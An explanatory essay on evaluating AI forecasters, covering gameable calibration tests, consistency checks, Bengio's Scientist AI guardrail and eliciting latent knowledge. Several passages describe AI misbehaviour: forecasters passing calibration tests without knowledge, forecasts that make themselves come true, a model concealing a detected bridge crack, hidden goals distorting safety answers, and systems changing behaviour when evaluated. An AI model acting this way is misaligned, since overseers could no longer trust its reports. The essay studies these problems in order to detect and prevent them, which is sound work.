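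Lance Fortnow and Vohra used limits on computing power instead. Their test treats the sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by a list of its factors, and fails a forecaster who gave a correct list a low probability. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which no published method does efficiently on an ordinary computer. Foster and Vohra conclude from this result that, more generally, people should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test vastly simpler than itself. Anyone who gives a highly capable AI a calibration test is in this situation.

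Comparing forecasters is more practical. For each forecaster, the test in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the products are f and g, the test's confidence in the first forecaster is f ÷ (f + g). In the paper's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. The products are then 0.24⁵ and 0.09⁵. The first is about 135 times the second, so the test's confidence in the first forecaster is 99.3%. The test correctly favors the forecaster who is closer to the true probability of 50%, even though both are wrong.

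Comparative tests work well if one of the forecasters knows the truth. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe an earlier result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who proved that such a test either identifies the informed forecaster or finds that the other one's forecasts are nearly the same. But Foster and Vohra report that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts. The comparisons between AI systems, superforecasters and market prices are therefore sound evidence about which is better, but they can't show that the best of them is good enough to rely on.

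### Strategic and mistaken forecasters

These theorems are about a forecaster who knows the test and is trying to pass it. A model that has merely learned something false doesn't adjust its forecasts to improve its record. The kidney model that failed in Toronto marked every child as needing surgery, and a simple silent trial revealed the error. The theorems are no reason to discount backtests and live forecasts for such a model.

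These results matter more if training favors systems that pass calibration tests. Developers who reward calibration alone, or who try many models and keep the best calibrated, are selecting for a property that requires no knowledge of the world. Rewarding a proper score on varied questions is safer, because a forecaster can improve its expected score by learning about the world.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can exploit a calibration test. Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. A shop that knows each day's chance publishes forecasts, and its customers buy umbrellas whenever the forecast is at least 50%. The shop sells umbrellas on half of the days if it forecasts honestly, but if it forecasts 50% every day, it sells them every day and is still perfectly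 calibrated, because it rains on half of all days.

Jain and Perchet prove that an informed forecaster can stay calibrated while blurring high and low probabilities together, but not while shifting their average. In the umbrella example, blurring raises the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25, so a rival who published honest forecasts would expose the shop. Without a rival, customers cannot know that 0.16 was possible. Users of an AI that is the only system able to forecast some subject would have the same problem.

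### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can find some errors without waiting for an outcome by comparing a model's answers with each other. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 70% chance, the two add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong by ten percentage points or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing AI systems that outperform their users by checking whether the systems' answers are consistent with each other. They adapted the method from software testing, where engineers check that related inputs produce suitably related outputs. In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. People can apply this rule without knowing anything about Argentina's players.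 A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one.

One test of the method used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. On 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling. Letting the program examine eight times as many continuations before answering still left between a seventh and a third of the failures.

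Few programs have a better record than Leela, but some of its individual judgments were badly wrong, so a good average may not justify trusting one important answer. The search also shows that consistency on randomly chosen questions is a poor guide to consistency on selected questions, such as those about the highest-rated of a million plans.

Fluri and colleagues found simpler failures in language models. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be worse in a later year than in an earlier one, although a record can only improve.

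### Does consistency track accuracy?

Consistency checks would be more valuable if consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten checks on several versions of eight language models. They wrote sets of logically related questions, asked the model each question separately, and compared the answers.

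They needed a common unit for different kinds of inconsistency, and one that they used was guaranteed profit. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will bet at those odds. Somebody can sell it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The more money a model could lose in this way, whatever happens, the less consistent it is. The actual measure uses a market maker whose prices move with each trade, which makes it stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1. For an event with stated probability p and its opposite with stated probability q, the guaranteed profit is

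−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero if p + q = 1, and about 0.01 for answers of 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count any set of answers with a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on two sets of questions that had since been settled, one from forecasting websites and the other from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent models had worse Brier scores.

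| Check | Rule | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
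| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, so their success is probably not just luck. The check on opposites is the easiest to understand, but its result on news questions was slightly in the wrong direction.

The correlation exists partly because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam with no forecasting in it, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The correlations for the ten checks combined were only slightly stronger, although a second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, gave 0.85 and 0.66. The comparison left out models that did worse than always answering 50%, and all the models date from 2024.

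Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the website questions and 52% of the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until nobody could profit from the differences between them. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

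Consistency is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, but it provides little evidence once developers train a model to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues suggest using a second AI to find the checks that a model is most likely to fail, which would make it harder to train the model to pass them.

Consistency checks work however far away the events are. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028, which people can use to compare models now. These checks have the lowest level of exposure, and they suit dangerous subjects as long as a computer compares the answers and nobody has to read them.

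### Consistent and wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites, rewording and implication. It fails the conditional check, because its answers for "A" and "B given A" multiply to 25%, but its answer for "A and B" is 50%. This may help explain why the conditional checks were better guides to accuracy. But a forecaster can pass all ten checks and still be badly wrong if it calculates every answer from a single set of mistaken probabilities. For example, someone who believes that it rains in the Sahara on 90% of days, independently of everything else, can answer any number of questions about Saharan weather without contradicting himself.

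The two hospital models, one in which the drug works and one in which it is useless, are a more realistic case. Both are complete and consistent and fit the records equally well, so they pass every check, but they give different predictions about what would happen if everyone got the drug. Even together, consistency checks and scores on passive forecasts can't show which model is right, and predictions about untried plans often have this problem.

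### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Bengio and colleagues argue from how developers would train a model, not from tests of the finished model's answers. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, has a predictor that estimates the probability of any statement. Its target, which they call the honest posterior, is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with broad initial beliefs and updating them correctly on a fixed set of data.

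Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest. First, developers rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. "The bridge is safe" in a newspaper becomes "the newspaper wrote that the bridge is safe", and the predictor must estimate whether the bridge is safe. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects. If a forecast of a bank run would cause one, a system that learned from the results of its own published forecasts could be rewarded for causing the run. The Scientist AI learns only from data collected before it published anything, so it gets no such reward. The counterfactual oracle design removes the same incentive by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.

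Under the rule, Bengio and colleagues also don't allow developers to choose between versions saved during a training run by the accuracy of their predictions after release, because a version could make its predictions come true by influencing events. Later events can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

A separate guardrail checks each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces one:

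P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All the predictors that training could start from are sorted into groups whose members have about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

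The theorem follows quickly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a group make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors.

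They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends nearly entirely on independence, the assumption that Butler and Finelli warned about in aircraft software. If a predictor wrongly treats a certain style of conversation as harmless, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous predictors might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Nobody can compute R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar error, but they note that such a search can only refute the claim that R is small.

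The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, questions designed to trick it, agents that others build on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. It doesn't cover unintended errors from missing data or too little computing power either. It measures danger by the honest posterior rather than by what would really happen, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard can still count as safe if the data contain no sign of it. The weather model trained without strong cyclones made this kind of mistake.

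The design is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting of data must achieve but don't give a complete method. LawZero is developing the system, and its plain-language account, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way. One problem it describes as open is how to make the predictor accurate about what would happen if it gave a different answer from the one it actually gives.

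### What a model has learned and what it answers

Even if training gives a model accurate knowledge, its answers may not express it. Alignment researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". A team including Paul Christiano described the problem in 2021, and it is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on an AI's honesty.

Suppose developers train a model to classify bridges as safe or unsafe and score its answers against inspectors' reports. The model could learn to judge whether a bridge is safe, or it could learn to predict what an inspector would write. The two methods get the same score wherever the inspectors are right, but they differ when a crack is too deep for any inspector to see. A model might detect the crack from vibration data and still answer "safe", because an inspector would write that. It would score very well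 against the reports, and its answers would be as consistent as the inspectors' own beliefs.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply. In their design, "the inspector wrote that the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is safe" are different statements, and people would ask about the second. Training requires the predictor to include a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why a source made it. The researchers expect the bridge's real condition to be the simplest explanation for many reports, repair bills and measurements together, so the predictor should learn to estimate it. A second component proposes reasons in plain language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. The final answer depends on these probabilities, which makes it harder to give reasons unrelated to the conclusion.

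This approach works best for knowledge that the model can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that a model could hold beliefs in its internal calculations that it never states, and that a hidden goal could distort its answers on safety while its explanations remained coherent. They argue that their guarantee doesn't require a full solution to this problem, because a harmful distortion would still require many coordinated errors. That argument depends again on R and C, which nobody can measure.

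Scored questions may also fail to expose a model that hides what it knows. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

Researchers can test parts of the reply on existing models. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers to "is this true?" and "did somebody claim this?", and checking that translating a question doesn't change the answer. Most of these are consistency checks and have the same limits. A stronger test would use bridges where engineers with better instruments later found hidden cracks. Developers could train a model only on the original inspectors' reports and the vibration data, then score its answers against the later findings. If the model identified the cracks the inspectors had missed, that would be good evidence that it was answering the question itself, at least for faults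 that somebody eventually found.
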